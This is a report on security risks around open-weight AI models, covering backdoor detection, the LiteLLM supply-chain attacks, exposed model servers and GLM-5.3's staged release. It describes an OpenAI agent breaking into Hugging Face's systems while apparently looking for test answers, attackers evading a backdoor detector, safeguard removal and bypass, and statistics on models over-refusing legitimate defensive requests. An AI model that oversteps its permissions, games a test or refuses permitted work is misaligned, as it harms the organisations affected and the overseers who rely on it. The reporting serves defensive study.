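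Most of these tests used small models and attackers who didn't try to evade the method. Khilar also tested attackers who did, including one who trained the model to keep its score on Khilar's measure low. The method then failed every time, although the backdoor still worked perfectly. A detector may become less useful once attackers know how it works.

False alarms become a serious problem at the scale of a hosting site. If the statistical detector could examine all of Hugging Face's 3.3 million public model repositories and kept its false-alarm rate of 9.7%, it would flag more than 300,000 clean ones. Bulut's rate of 2.2% would still produce about 70,000 false alarms. The scanner raised none among 13 models, but with so small a sample its true rate could be as high as about 20%. These methods are better suited to a company examining a few models closely than to a site screening everything.

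### Whether widely used models contain planted backdoors

None of these detection studies reports a planted backdoor in a widely used model. The backdoored models they examined came from researchers. But Zeng and colleagues describe an earlier demonstration in which, in 2023, the company Mithril Security edited an older open model to state a particular falsehood and uploaded it to Hugging Face, a public site. The edited model still performed normally on standard tests.

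The closest thing to a search of real models is Zeng and colleagues' test of 103 public ones. GPT-6 Astra flagged one and Claude flagged two. The researchers counted these as false alarms because they had assumed all 103 were clean. That assumption is reasonable for measuring error rates, but it means the study was not designed to discover a real backdoor. The sample was also small, and the inspectors missed many of the backdoors the researchers had planted.

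Ordinary use might not expose a backdoor either. If a rare phrase made a model write one insecure line of code, the programmer would probably take it for a mistake. Zeng and colleagues therefore advise users to restrict what an agent can access and to require a person's approval before it runs a consequential command. These precautions limit the damage even if every inspection misses the backdoor.

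## The compromised LiteLLM packages

In 2026, attackers twice published malicious versions of LiteLLM, a Python package that many AI applications depend on. Their malware copied passwords and access keys from computers that installed the package. The attackers did not tamper with any model, so the malware threatened users of closed models as much as users of open-weight ones.

### Why a request router holds valuable keys

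Each AI provider has its own format for requests. LiteLLM lets a programmer write requests in one format and translates them for more than 100 models. Many companies run it as a gateway, a shared server that passes on requests from all their applications. KIberblick's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (2026) explains that teams use the gateway to reach OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and models on their own machines, and to set budgets and keep records.

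To do this, the gateway needs an access key for every outside provider. Anyone who copies the keys can use the models at the company's expense. *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack Exposes Credentials Across AI Ecosystems* (Underhill, 2026) adds that LiteLLM often has access to cloud credentials and to settings for Kubernetes, a system for running software across many servers. An attacker who gets into the gateway may therefore be able to reach much of the company's network.

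Wiz, a cloud security company owned by Google, reports in *Three’s a Crowd* (2026) that LiteLLM is present in 36% of cloud environments. Some users have it only because another package installed it.

### From a security scanner to PyPI

The March attack began with Trivy, a program that scans software for security flaws. On 19 March 2026, attackers redirected version labels in a public Trivy repository to a malicious release, according to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*. Someone who requested a familiar version could then receive malware. Researchers attribute the attack to a group called TeamPCP.

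LiteLLM's developers ran Trivy in the automated system that tested and published their package. The system did not require a fixed version of Trivy, so it fetched the malicious one. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, explain that every step shared one environment, which also contained long-lived credentials for publishing on PyPI. Trivy did not need these credentials, but the malware inside it could read them.

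On 24 March, the attackers used the stolen access to upload LiteLLM 1.82.7, and soon afterwards 1.82.8, directly to PyPI, bypassing LiteLLM's release process. The source code on GitHub remained clean, as Underhill notes, so a programmer who inspected it would have found nothing wrong.

*Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* (Willison, 2026) explains that the malware in version 1.82.7 could run only after a program loaded the package. Version 1.82.8 added a file that Python runs every time it starts, so any Python program on a machine with that version could set off the malware, even one that did not use LiteLLM.

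The malware collected cloud credentials, database passwords, Kubernetes tokens and the keys that administrators use to log in to other machines. It encrypted them and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's. According to Trend Micro (2026), a security company, the malware also tried to take over whole Kubernetes clusters and install programs that would let the attackers return.

Stolen credentials can lead to further attacks of the same kind. If an infected computer belongs to someone who maintains another package, the attackers may find a token for publishing that package too. PyPI's *Incident Report* describes this as a cycle that continues as long as it yields new credentials.

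A programming mistake helped expose the March malware. The malware started a new Python process, which triggered it again, and the processes multiplied until one engineer's computer ran out of memory. He traced the problem to LiteLLM and published his findings. Trend Micro argues that nobody would have noticed the theft if the attackers had written better code. That is probably too pessimistic, since Sonatype's *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer* reports that the company's automated tools detected both versions within seconds. However, Sonatype sells those tools, and the package stayed online for people who didn't use them.

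The attackers also tried to suppress the warning by using a compromised GitHub account to close the public report of the problem, and they made 70 of the developer's private repositories public, according to Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*.

### How many installs took the newest version

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the malicious versions were online for about 40 minutes. PyPI's report gives 2 hours and 32 minutes, and Sonatype says at least two hours. PyPI's figure is more convincing because PyPI runs the index and received its first report of malware 79 minutes after the upload. It blocked the package 72 minutes later.

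PyPI also estimated how many systems install whatever version is newest. LiteLLM normally gets 15 to 20 million installs a week, or about 1,700 a minute. At that rate, PyPI would have expected about 258,000 installs in 152 minutes. It recorded more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions, about 46% of that total. The other systems were presumably set to install an older version.

The estimated share of installs that took the malicious versions depends on the normal install rate. It would be 53% at 15 million installs a week and 39% at 20 million. Trend Micro reported 3.4 million downloads in a single day around the time of the attack, and at that rate the share would be about a third. Even the lowest estimate means that a large minority of systems would run new LiteLLM code before anyone had checked it.

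One company's automated systems can account for hundreds of downloads, so the number of downloads, as with model files, is not the number of victims. Some of those systems hold few secrets, while others can publish software or change a company's servers.

### Tracing the victims

LiteLLM is the best-documented downstream victim of the Trivy compromise. PyPI confirms another, the telnyx package, which programs use to connect to the communications company Telnyx. Attackers published a version containing the same kind of credential-stealing malware, and it remained available for 3 hours and 42 minutes. PyPI links both attacks to a token exposed through Trivy, so the telnyx attack may not have required anything stolen from LiteLLM's users.

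Identifying the companies whose data the attackers had collected took much longer. The security company G DATA (2026) wrote in August that a report from the research firm CloudSEK had only just revealed their names. eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* describes an archive of 433,909 stolen files found by another firm, Hudson Rock. The archive included 118,829 records from automated build systems, which Hudson Rock linked to 2,488 business domains.

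CloudSEK estimated that the attack may have exposed more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 automated build processes. The second figure is almost identical to the number of files in Hudson Rock's archive, so it may be a count of files rather than separate processes. A company's name in a stolen file doesn't prove that anyone later broke into its systems.

The archive does not show how much harm the compromised LiteLLM packages did on their own. SOCRadar, which monitors cybercrime, reports that the attackers had been collecting data for five days before they uploaded the malicious versions, so some of the files probably came from Trivy or other compromised tools. SOCRadar also found brokers offering the data on Telegram, with links to a ransomware programme. Attackers could still break into a company that never replaced its keys, even months after it removed the malware.

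### The second attack in October

The October attack started in May, when someone mistakenly published a settings file containing the master key to an experimental LiteLLM tool for running AI agents. Jensen and Wang (2026) write in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* that the company quickly noticed and removed the file but failed to revoke the key.

The tool let agents propose changes to code on GitHub. It used a login token from the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation, and the token was not restricted to the tasks the agents needed. On 10 October, an attacker used the old master key to get into the tool and copied this token. GitHub treated the token as having already passed two-factor authentication, so the attacker did not have to confirm sensitive changes with a second device.

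The attacker then stole tokens from two engineers and tried to make the release system fetch its code from a malicious repository. When the change did not get approval, the attacker used the owner's token to turn off the restrictions.

LiteLLM releases normally needed approval from a special account tied to a physical device in the company's office. Earlier that week, the company had relaxed this rule to speed up releases, so that any engineer could start a release and any other could approve it. The attacker started the malicious release with one stolen account and approved it with another. Jensen and Wang point out that the owner's token could have removed the office-device rule anyway. The temporary change probably made the attack less conspicuous, but the attack was possible without it.

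Version 1.107.0 reached PyPI on 21 October. Like the March malware, it ran whenever Python started. According to The Hacker News' *LiteLLM Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Delivering Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (2026), it also searched LiteLLM's database for saved provider keys and checked a GitHub page every hour for further instructions.

| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| First access | A malicious scanner copied publishing credentials | A leaked master key led to the owner's GitHub token |
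| Publication | The attackers uploaded files directly to PyPI | LiteLLM's release system published the files |
| Time on PyPI | 152 minutes | About 104 minutes |
| Malicious downloads | More than 119,000 | About 49,000 |
| Official Docker images | Safe | Some contained the malware |

The official LiteLLM Docker image, a ready-made bundle of software, was safe in March because it used fixed versions of its packages. In October, the attacker's release included new images, and KIberblick found that general labels such as "latest" and "main-stable" pointed to them. People who had avoided the first attack by using the official image could therefore be compromised by the second.

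Malicious downloads fell from about 780 a minute in March to 470 in October. More users may have pinned LiteLLM to a specific version after the first attack, but the figures come from different organisations, and demand for LiteLLM may also have changed.

The October thieves were testing stolen Amazon cloud logins within about four and a half hours of the upload, according to findings by Wiz reported in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). They wanted to see which AI models the accounts could use, a common step before running those models at the victims' expense. By 26 October, no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach. Australian police have charged two alleged members of TeamPCP, but Martin describes the October attacker as unidentified.

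### Whether the March fixes addressed the cause

After March, LiteLLM's developers pinned the versions of software used in their release process and began separating its steps. They also adopted short-lived publishing credentials and began signing their Docker images. These measures addressed the route the first attackers had taken, because a compromised scanner should no longer have been running in the same environment as a long-lived PyPI credential.

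The October attacker took over the release system itself. The new publishing credentials offered no protection because the system obtained them as it would for any legitimate release. The system also signed the attacker's release. As with model files, a valid signature did not mean that the contents were safe.

The two attacks took different routes, but both exploited credentials that gave too much access and remained valid for too long. LiteLLM applied this lesson to its publishing process after March, but then left an unrestricted owner token in an experimental agent tool. The company initially said that the attacker had defeated "multiple independent security controls", but the controls were not fully independent, because one account could override several of them.

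On 15 November, LiteLLM also began signing releases without a permanently stored key, which removes a secret that an attacker might steal. The change would not have prevented the October release, because the attacker could make the official system sign the malware.

### Lock files

A lock file records the exact version and digital fingerprint of every package an application uses, and the installer rejects any file that does not match. Anyone with a lock file made before either attack could have reinstalled LiteLLM safely while the malicious version was online.

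PyPI warns that a list of package names and version numbers is not a full lock file, because it lacks the packages' fingerprints. Labels can also mislead users, as happened when attackers redirected Trivy's existing labels, so a company that uses a Docker image should record the image's fingerprint rather than rely on a label such as "latest".

A lock file does not check whether a package is safe. A programmer who updated the file during one of the attacks could have recorded the malicious version and then installed it on every company server. The benefit is that new code is installed only after a person or a chosen update process updates the file.

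### Waiting periods and delayed patches

An installer can ignore any version published in the last few days (PyPI gives three days as an example). Even a one-day wait would have prevented automatic installation of both malicious LiteLLM releases and the malicious telnyx release, since PyPI blocked each within four hours.

A package that is online for a shorter time can still cause harm. According to G DATA, one of Anthropic's AI models placed a malicious package on PyPI during an attack it had launched independently. The package was online for less than an hour and infected 15 systems.

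A waiting period works only if someone discovers the malware before the period ends. An attacker could write malware that does nothing suspicious for a week. If almost everyone waited, there would also be fewer early victims to report malware, although researchers and automated scanners could still inspect new packages.

The main drawback of waiting to install updates is that it also delays security fixes. On 15 October, *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* (Woollacott, 2026) reported advice to patch LiteLLM immediately. Six days later, a system that automatically installed the newest version would have received malware. A fixed three-day wait would have avoided the malware but left the earlier flaws open for longer.

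PyPI therefore recommends combining a waiting period with a tool that identifies important fixes. Dependabot and Renovate, two programs that help developers update packages, skip the wait for security updates by default. Developers then get urgent fixes sooner, but only if the tool recognises them as urgent.

AI makes it more dangerous to delay installing a patch, because a model can compare the old and new versions of a program and find the flaw that the patch repairs. Jensen, Dholakia and Jaffer (2026), in *Introducing the LiteLLM Private Registry*, say that LiteLLM now assumes attacks will follow the release of a fix even if the flaw has not been publicly described. The company tested a private registry from 6 to 27 October, giving enterprise customers a fix three weeks before publishing it. The fix was for a critical flaw that affected only those customers.

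This gave customers time to update before attackers could study the patch. But staff had to build, test and publish every release twice, and the trial ran a week longer because the company struggled to make sure every customer had applied the fix.

The work also coincided with a push to issue more releases and add fixes to older versions. LiteLLM had relaxed the approval rule because of this push, just before the malicious release. Faster patching can therefore weaken the checks that protect users from malicious updates, especially at a small company.

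LiteLLM has since made the private service permanent. If a flaw affects everyone, enterprise customers could receive the fix before people who use the free version. Jensen and colleagues say they are considering how to include other users, though sharing a secret patch more widely makes it more likely to leak.

### Short-lived publishing credentials

PyPI's Trusted Publishers system issues a temporary credential to an approved release process on a service such as GitHub, so the developer does not have to store a permanent PyPI token. In March, this would have left the malicious scanner with no long-lived token to steal. Malware running inside the publishing step could still misuse a temporary credential, but only until it expired.

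The system can also attach a record of how a package reached PyPI. A release uploaded outside the usual process would lack that record, which could alert users who check for it. The record would have helped more in March than in October, when the attacker used the normal release system.

To stop an attack like October's, a developer needs an approval step that the owner of the GitHub organisation cannot override. LiteLLM's office device was a good start, but the attacker controlled a GitHub account that could bypass it. Requiring the device through a separate service would have forced the attacker to compromise something else as well.

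### Other AI packages and add-ons for agents

In May 2026, attackers published a malicious version of another AI package, mistralai, which Python programs use to reach the French developer Mistral's models. The same campaign affected more than 170 packages on npm, the main package index for JavaScript. Developers can reduce their exposure to such attacks by relying on fewer packages. LiteLLM avoided this attack because it contacts Mistral's service directly and does not install mistralai.

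Add-ons for AI agents can also expose users who may never install a Python package themselves. One common type, the MCP server, gives an agent access to a tool or data source. LiteLLM warned in its March notice that MCP servers and agent frameworks could install the malicious package automatically if they did not require a specific version of LiteLLM. SOCRadar lists CrewAI and OpenHands, two popular agent frameworks, among the software that depended on LiteLLM.

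In such a case, the add-on's author may be honest and its own code may be unchanged, but the user still receives malware because the installer fetches a compromised package that the add-on needs. Reading the add-on's code would not reveal this, so the user also has to check the packages it depends on.

Agents are attractive targets because users often give them access to code, email or cloud accounts. The October malware searched for login files belonging to AI development tools. Running each add-on in a separate environment with only the keys it needs limits the damage here too.

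## The Hugging Face intrusion and the flaws in model servers

Hugging Face hosts more than three million public model repositories, so an attacker who controlled the site could reach far more people than one who controlled a single package such as LiteLLM. In July 2026 an intruder got into part of the company's internal systems by uploading a dataset. The company found no sign that the intruder had changed any public model.

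### How a dataset opened the way in

People publish datasets as well as models on Hugging Face, and the company's machines process the datasets so that visitors can search them. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder's dataset exploited two weaknesses in this process. The summary of the company's longer account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on 27 July, explains both weaknesses and is quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

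The first involved HDF5, a file format for large tables of numbers. An HDF5 file can refer to data stored in a separate file, and the intruder's dataset referred to files on the processing machine. The machine read those files as part of the dataset and returned their contents, including access tokens and the processing program's source code.

The second weakness gave the intruder control. The dataset's settings contained a template in Jinja2, the language developers also use for chat templates. When the machine filled in the template, it ran the intruder's code.

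From that machine, the intruder copied credentials for cloud services and clusters (groups of servers that work together), then moved into several internal clusters. The intruder was an AI agent running on OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability with reduced safeguards, and the agent was apparently looking for the answers to the test (OpenAI, 2026).

Dubach writes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the agent was inside Hugging Face's systems from Saturday 11 July until the company cut it off on 13 July. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that its weekend cover had been weak.

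The danger of running code that comes with a dataset was well known. Hugging Face's public library for loading datasets removed the option to run such code in July 2025 (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*). A year later, an uploader could still run code on the company's own machines.

### What the intruder reached

The intruder read no customer content except five datasets whose names and files suggested a connection to the test. It also read some records of searches on the dataset server.

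The intruder got further into the company's own systems. Dubach lists an internal database, service credentials, a few source-code repositories and a stored secret containing 136 keys. The intruder also obtained write permissions, which allow changes, but Hugging Face's controls blocked 84 operations on its stores of credentials and cluster keys.

Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications hosted on the site). It also checked its published packages and container images and found them clean. Dubach cautions that searching the available logs cannot prove that nothing else left the company. The finding about published software is firmer because staff can compare a package with the code it should contain, whereas copying a password doesn't change it. As a precaution, Hugging Face advised users to replace their access tokens.

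Tampering with public models could have harmed far more people than the five malicious GGUF models that Malspark found. Those came from unknown accounts and had only a few thousand downloads in total. The larger gpt-oss model alone gets more than 3 million downloads a month, or about 100,000 a day. Even allowing for repeat downloads, a poisoned chat template in a repository that popular could have reached thousands of systems before anyone noticed.

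A backdoor in the weights would have been harder to find. Comparing a file's digital fingerprint with the one on the site might not have helped, because an attacker who could replace the file could probably replace the fingerprint too. Users would have needed an older copy to compare, or a signature made with a key that Hugging Face does not hold.

Malicious code in the company's own software packages could have stolen credentials from people who installed them, as the LiteLLM releases did. Neither Dubach nor the summary Schneier quotes shows whether the intruder's permissions would have allowed either kind of tampering.

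### Analysing the attack with GLM-5.2

The investigators had more than 17,000 recorded events to examine. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most of the intruder's actions failed, so staff had to pick out the few that mattered.

They first tried closed models. The records contained real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face later identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and said they had "refused a large part of that work".

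Staff then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines. They used it to reconstruct the order of events, list the credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from false trails. They also decoded most of the commands the intruder had encrypted. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Because the model ran locally, the attack records and the credentials in them never left the company.

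Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies, according to an account by Rob T. Lee published by SANS, a security training organisation. Lee co-wrote a post-mortem that Hugging Face's team reviewed. The intruder had left pieces of test code on many machines, and staff could not distinguish them from real rootkits, which are malicious programs that hide deep in a system.

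### Whether the case supports open release

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that open models let staff do the work "without asking anyone's permission" (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). His business depends on open models, but other evidence also shows that safeguards hinder defenders.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 requests from a competition in which students defend computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, yet three AI models refused 12.2% of them overall, including 34.3% of requests for help analysing malware and 43.8% of requests for help strengthening a system's defences. These figures count vague, unhelpful answers as refusals.

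Models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of other requests. They also refused 21.8% of requests stating that the work was authorised, but 13.7% of the same requests after the researchers reworded them to remove that statement. A defender who tries to explain the situation may therefore get less help, perhaps because attackers often make the same claim.

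Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 refused 6.6% of the requests, compared with 10.2% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 19.5% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Three models from 2024 are too small a sample to show a general difference between open and closed models. However, a defender who has a model's weights can remove any remaining refusals. None of the models refused requests to analyse logs, but Hugging Face's logs were a harder case because they were full of the intruder's code.

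Providers of closed models can reduce the problem by loosening restrictions for approved defenders. According to *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable*, security professionals can apply to Anthropic for fewer restrictions, and OpenAI has a similar programme. OpenAI accepted Hugging Face into its programme after the attack. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic expected Fable to block some harmless requests at first and was working to improve its safeguards.

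Special access would prevent refusals only for defenders approved before an attack begins, and they would still have to send the attack records to another company. Lee therefore advises security teams to test a capable open-weight model in advance. Hugging Face gives the same advice, though a small company might struggle to follow it because GLM-5.2 needs expensive hardware.

David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, cited the case as a reason not to restrict American models on tasks that Chinese models perform. Hugging Face had written that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". That caution is reasonable, because a filter that wrongly blocks a defender may also block a criminal who wants to repair malware. An open-weight model that helps the defender will usually help the criminal too.

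The benefit of a release also depends on what defenders could use without it, just as marginal risk depends on what attackers already have. GLM-5.2 had been available for only about a month, and without it Hugging Face could have tried an older open-weight model or done more of the analysis by hand. The case is good evidence that defenders need at least one capable model they can run themselves. It is weaker evidence for releasing each new model, because nobody has compared GLM-5.2 with the alternatives on the same records.

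### ShadowMQ and the copied flaw

Hugging Face's processing machine ran code because it treated part of a dataset as instructions. Programs that run models have done the same with messages they receive. In November 2025, Oligo Security described one such flaw, which it named ShadowMQ, in several widely used model servers (The Hacker News, 2025).

A large model often runs as several processes that exchange messages, sometimes across different machines. The affected servers used a messaging library called ZeroMQ. Its Python version includes a convenient function that receives a message and unpacks it with pickle, so code hidden in the message runs just as it does when a program opens a malicious pickle file.

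The servers did not check who had sent a message, so anyone who could reach the connection could send a malicious message and run code on the server without a password or any change to the model. On a shared cluster, the attacker might then steal conversations or credentials, or move to other machines.

Oligo first found the flaw in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024. It then found nearly identical code in other projects and traced much of it to copying. The vulnerable file in SGLang began with "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular's Max Server reused code from both SGLang and vLLM.

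| Project | Response by November 2025 |
|---|---|
| Meta's Llama Stack | Replaced pickle with JSON, a text format that holds only data |
| vLLM | Made a newer engine without the flaw the default |
| Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM | Added a check that the sender knows a secret key |
| Modular's Max Server | Replaced pickle with msgpack, a compact data format |
| SGLang | Made incomplete fixes |
| Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve, a research project | Left the flaw in place |

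Replacing pickle removes the cause of the flaw, because a message in the new format cannot carry instructions for Python to run. Requiring a secret key blocks people without the key, but if the server still unpacks pickle, someone who steals it can still run code on the server.

Copied code is harder to repair than a shared package. When maintainers fix a flaw in a package, every project that depends on it can install the new version. A fix to vLLM did not repair SGLang, which had its own copy of the flawed code. A software bill of materials would probably not reveal the copied code, since it normally lists whole packages and not passages taken from them.

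Oligo demonstrated attacks on the Nvidia and Modular servers but reported no real attack through these flaws. It also found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet, some of which clearly belonged to working model servers. That figure does not measure how many servers were vulnerable, because much other software uses ZeroMQ. Most model servers should exchange ZeroMQ messages only on a private network, but an intruder who has entered the network, as happened at Hugging Face, can still use such a flaw to reach more machines.

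### The same mistake in SGLang in 2026

Similar flaws remained in SGLang. In March 2026 CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates the repair of software flaws, warned of another ZeroMQ connection that unpacked pickle data from unidentified senders, in a part of SGLang that generates images and other media. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-3059* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 9.8 out of 10. In July CERT/CC described another such connection, in a backup feature for models that run across many chips. That flaw has a patch, and Action1's *CVE-2026-14890* mentions no verified attacks. Each flaw affects only servers that use the relevant feature and that an attacker can reach over the network.

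CERT/CC also reported that SGLang could undo PyTorch's protection against malicious model files. When SGLang updated a model from Hugging Face, it could fall back to a setting that allows code in the weights file to run. Two other flaws let outsiders obtain a server's access keys or copy its model weights. Copying weights can do harm when they are not already public, and many companies run unpublished models that they have fine-tuned on private data.

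### Counting servers open to the internet

Many model servers can be reached without exploiting a flaw in their code, because their owners have left them open. Ollama, for example, normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but owners can change one setting to make it accept requests from anywhere. They may do this just to use the model from another device.

In January 2026 SentinelLABS, the research arm of a security company, and Censys, which scans the internet, published a count of these servers. They found 175,108 Ollama hosts in 130 countries over 293 days of scanning (SentinelLABS, *Silent Brothers*). Slightly more than 30% were in China (The Hacker News, 2026).

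Far fewer hosts were open at any one time. The scans found 36% of the hosts only once, and a steady core of about 23,000 accounted for most of the observations. Home internet addresses also change, so the scanners may have counted some computers more than once.

Other counts vary widely. NewMaxx (2026), in *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE*, cites the security company Cyera's estimate of roughly 300,000 exposed Ollama servers. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) found 320,102 public services, but across 15 kinds of server software. AI Productivity's *25,000 Ollama Servers Left Open to the Internet, 30% in the EU* gives a total close to SentinelLABS's steady core.

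AI Productivity also reports a 22-fold increase in seven months. That would mean only about 1,100 servers were open in the autumn of 2025, when SentinelLABS was already finding many thousands, so the increase probably reflects a change in search methods more than a sudden rise in exposure. The best estimate of how many Ollama servers an attacker could rely on from day to day is in the low tens of thousands. The larger totals better indicate how many owners have left a server exposed at some point.

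### What a stranger can do with an open server

The simplest abuse is to use the model for free. A criminal could have it write spam or phishing messages while the owner pays for the electricity. Malware such as PromptLock could send its requests to an open server instead of one rented from a company that might shut it down. But most of these servers would give an attacker only modest help. In SentinelLABS's scans, the most common model size was 8 to 14 billion weights, and the most common families were Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2. At least 201 hosts had standing instructions that told the model to ignore its safety rules.

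An open server may also expose private information. If the owner has connected the model to company documents, an outsider can ask the model to summarize them. Cyera found a flaw in Ollama's loader for GGUF files that let an outsider use three requests to read parts of the server's memory, including access keys and other users' conversations. Ollama had fixed the flaw in February 2026, more than two months before Cyera disclosed it, but the fix protects only people who installed the update.

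SentinelLABS considers servers whose models can use tools the most dangerous, because a stranger might get the model to run commands or change files. Over 48% of the hosts advertised this ability. However, this shows only that the model can request an action, which a separate application normally has to carry out. Many of these hosts may have no tools connected, so 48% is better read as an upper limit on the share an attacker could control this way.

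Getting owners to secure their servers is difficult. SentinelLABS could not classify the networks behind 16% to 19% of its observations. A cloud company can warn its customers or disconnect a machine, but a server in someone's home may have no security team to contact. Owners can fix the problem most reliably by restoring Ollama's default setting or requiring a password for outside connections.

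## The staged release of GLM-5.3 and the rules of hosting sites

A developer can limit misuse of an open-weight model only before the weights are public. Z.ai tried to do this in August 2026 by releasing GLM-5.3 in stages. Once the weights were public, hosting sites such as Hugging Face had to decide which altered copies to allow.

### Two weeks between launch and weights

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that the company wanted about two weeks to finish its security assessments and strengthen the model's safeguards. Selected security partners got access first, in controlled settings, followed by subscribers and API customers. Z.ai published the weights on the evening of 28 August, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026).

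Z.ai said it staged the release because of the model's skill at hacking, which it wrote had "developed faster than we expected" in its model card, *GLM-5.3*. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise. But according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, in the newsletter The Batch, the company had not expected the model to improve so much at exploiting the flaws it found. On ExploitBench, a test of building attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and 78.0% for Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.

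Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Moonshot had already planned a similar delay for Kimi K3, which it launched on 16 July with the weights due by 27 July, a gap three days shorter than Z.ai's.

While the main model's weights were pending, Z.ai published those of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, which has 320 billion weights and an MIT licence. The Batch gives no hacking scores for Flash, so it is unclear how much of the concern applied to it.

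### What the partners could change

ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) names two Chinese universities and six Chinese security companies or laboratories that worked with Z.ai on testing. The tests found 2,436 verified vulnerabilities in 269 software projects. ChinaTechNews describes more than 1,000 of these as medium to high risk, while Axios calls a similar number critical or high, so the share of dangerous flaws is uncertain.

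Before the weights came out, partners could report flaws in other people's software so that its maintainers could start fixing them, and show Z.ai which harmful requests its safeguards missed. Z.ai could then train the model to refuse more of those requests, or postpone the release. The model card lists no change that resulted from the testing.

Most of the safeguards Z.ai could strengthen would not apply to downloaded copies of the model. Baptista and Chen describe three layers of protection: screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to reject malicious tasks. The first two run on Z.ai's servers, so only the refusal training came with the download. Z.ai also promised to reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users, but it can enforce this only on its own service. The company acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used the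 public weights.

GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all its gains came from later training. In principle, Z.ai could have made a deeper change by repeating that training without the hacking exercises and publishing the result, much as Moonshot later cut hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro. But two weeks was probably too short for that, and the company was promoting the hacking skill as a benefit for defenders.

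The licence adds little protection. It allows commercial use and fine-tuning, and requires a security review only from organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer the model as a service. This requirement covers the largest cloud companies, which already have security teams, but not small hosting companies with looser rules.

### What outsiders found after the release

CAISI, the American government's testing institute, called the previous model's safeguards and security "mixed" in its July *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Z.ai does not seem to have fixed the problem in GLM-5.3. A month after the new model's weights came out, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic used simple techniques to get around its safeguards in most attempts. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) puts the cost of removing the safeguards altogether at about $1,200.

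Anthropic also compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it had restricted to trusted defenders in April. On known browser flaws, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts (12%), according to Vonk, and Mythos Preview succeeded in 56, a difference that could easily be chance. On a second test, which required taking full control of open-source programs, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% of tasks, Mythos Preview in 6%, and GLM-5.2 in none.

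The first comparison used ExploitBench, on which Z.ai reported 54.4%. Z.ai's number differs from Anthropic's because it includes partial progress towards an attack, while Anthropic counted only completed attacks.

Organizations other than Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, reached similar conclusions. On 17 September, CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity. The security company Irregular tested it on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once, the best result the company had seen from an openly available model. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) adds that the model repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that its ability to write attack code was more than double that of the previous model, as reported in 日本時事新聞's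 *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

All of these assessments appeared after the weights were public. The delay would have been more useful if independent testers had published their results during it, as the British and American institutes did with NIST's joint assessment of Kimi K3, which appeared when that model's weights had yet to be released.

### The framework Z.ai wrote with Concordia AI

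In November 2026, Z.ai and Concordia AI published a framework by Tse and colleagues for how a developer should decide whether to release a powerful model openly. It builds on an earlier framework for AI in general, which defines "red lines" (outcomes nobody should accept) and "yellow lines" (early warnings). The new framework adapts these to open release, where the developer loses control of the model once it is out.

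It asks the developer to consider four factors together:

- **Deployment environment** is where and how people will run the model, including what oversight exists there. An open-weight model may end up anywhere from a hobbyist's computer to a hospital.
- **Threat source** is who or what could cause harm. Tse and colleagues divide people into ordinary users, skilled developers with one powerful machine, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to the developer's own.
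- **Enabling capability** is what the model can do. For an open-weight model, this means the most that a well-resourced attacker could get out of it by fine-tuning, and not what the published version does when asked.
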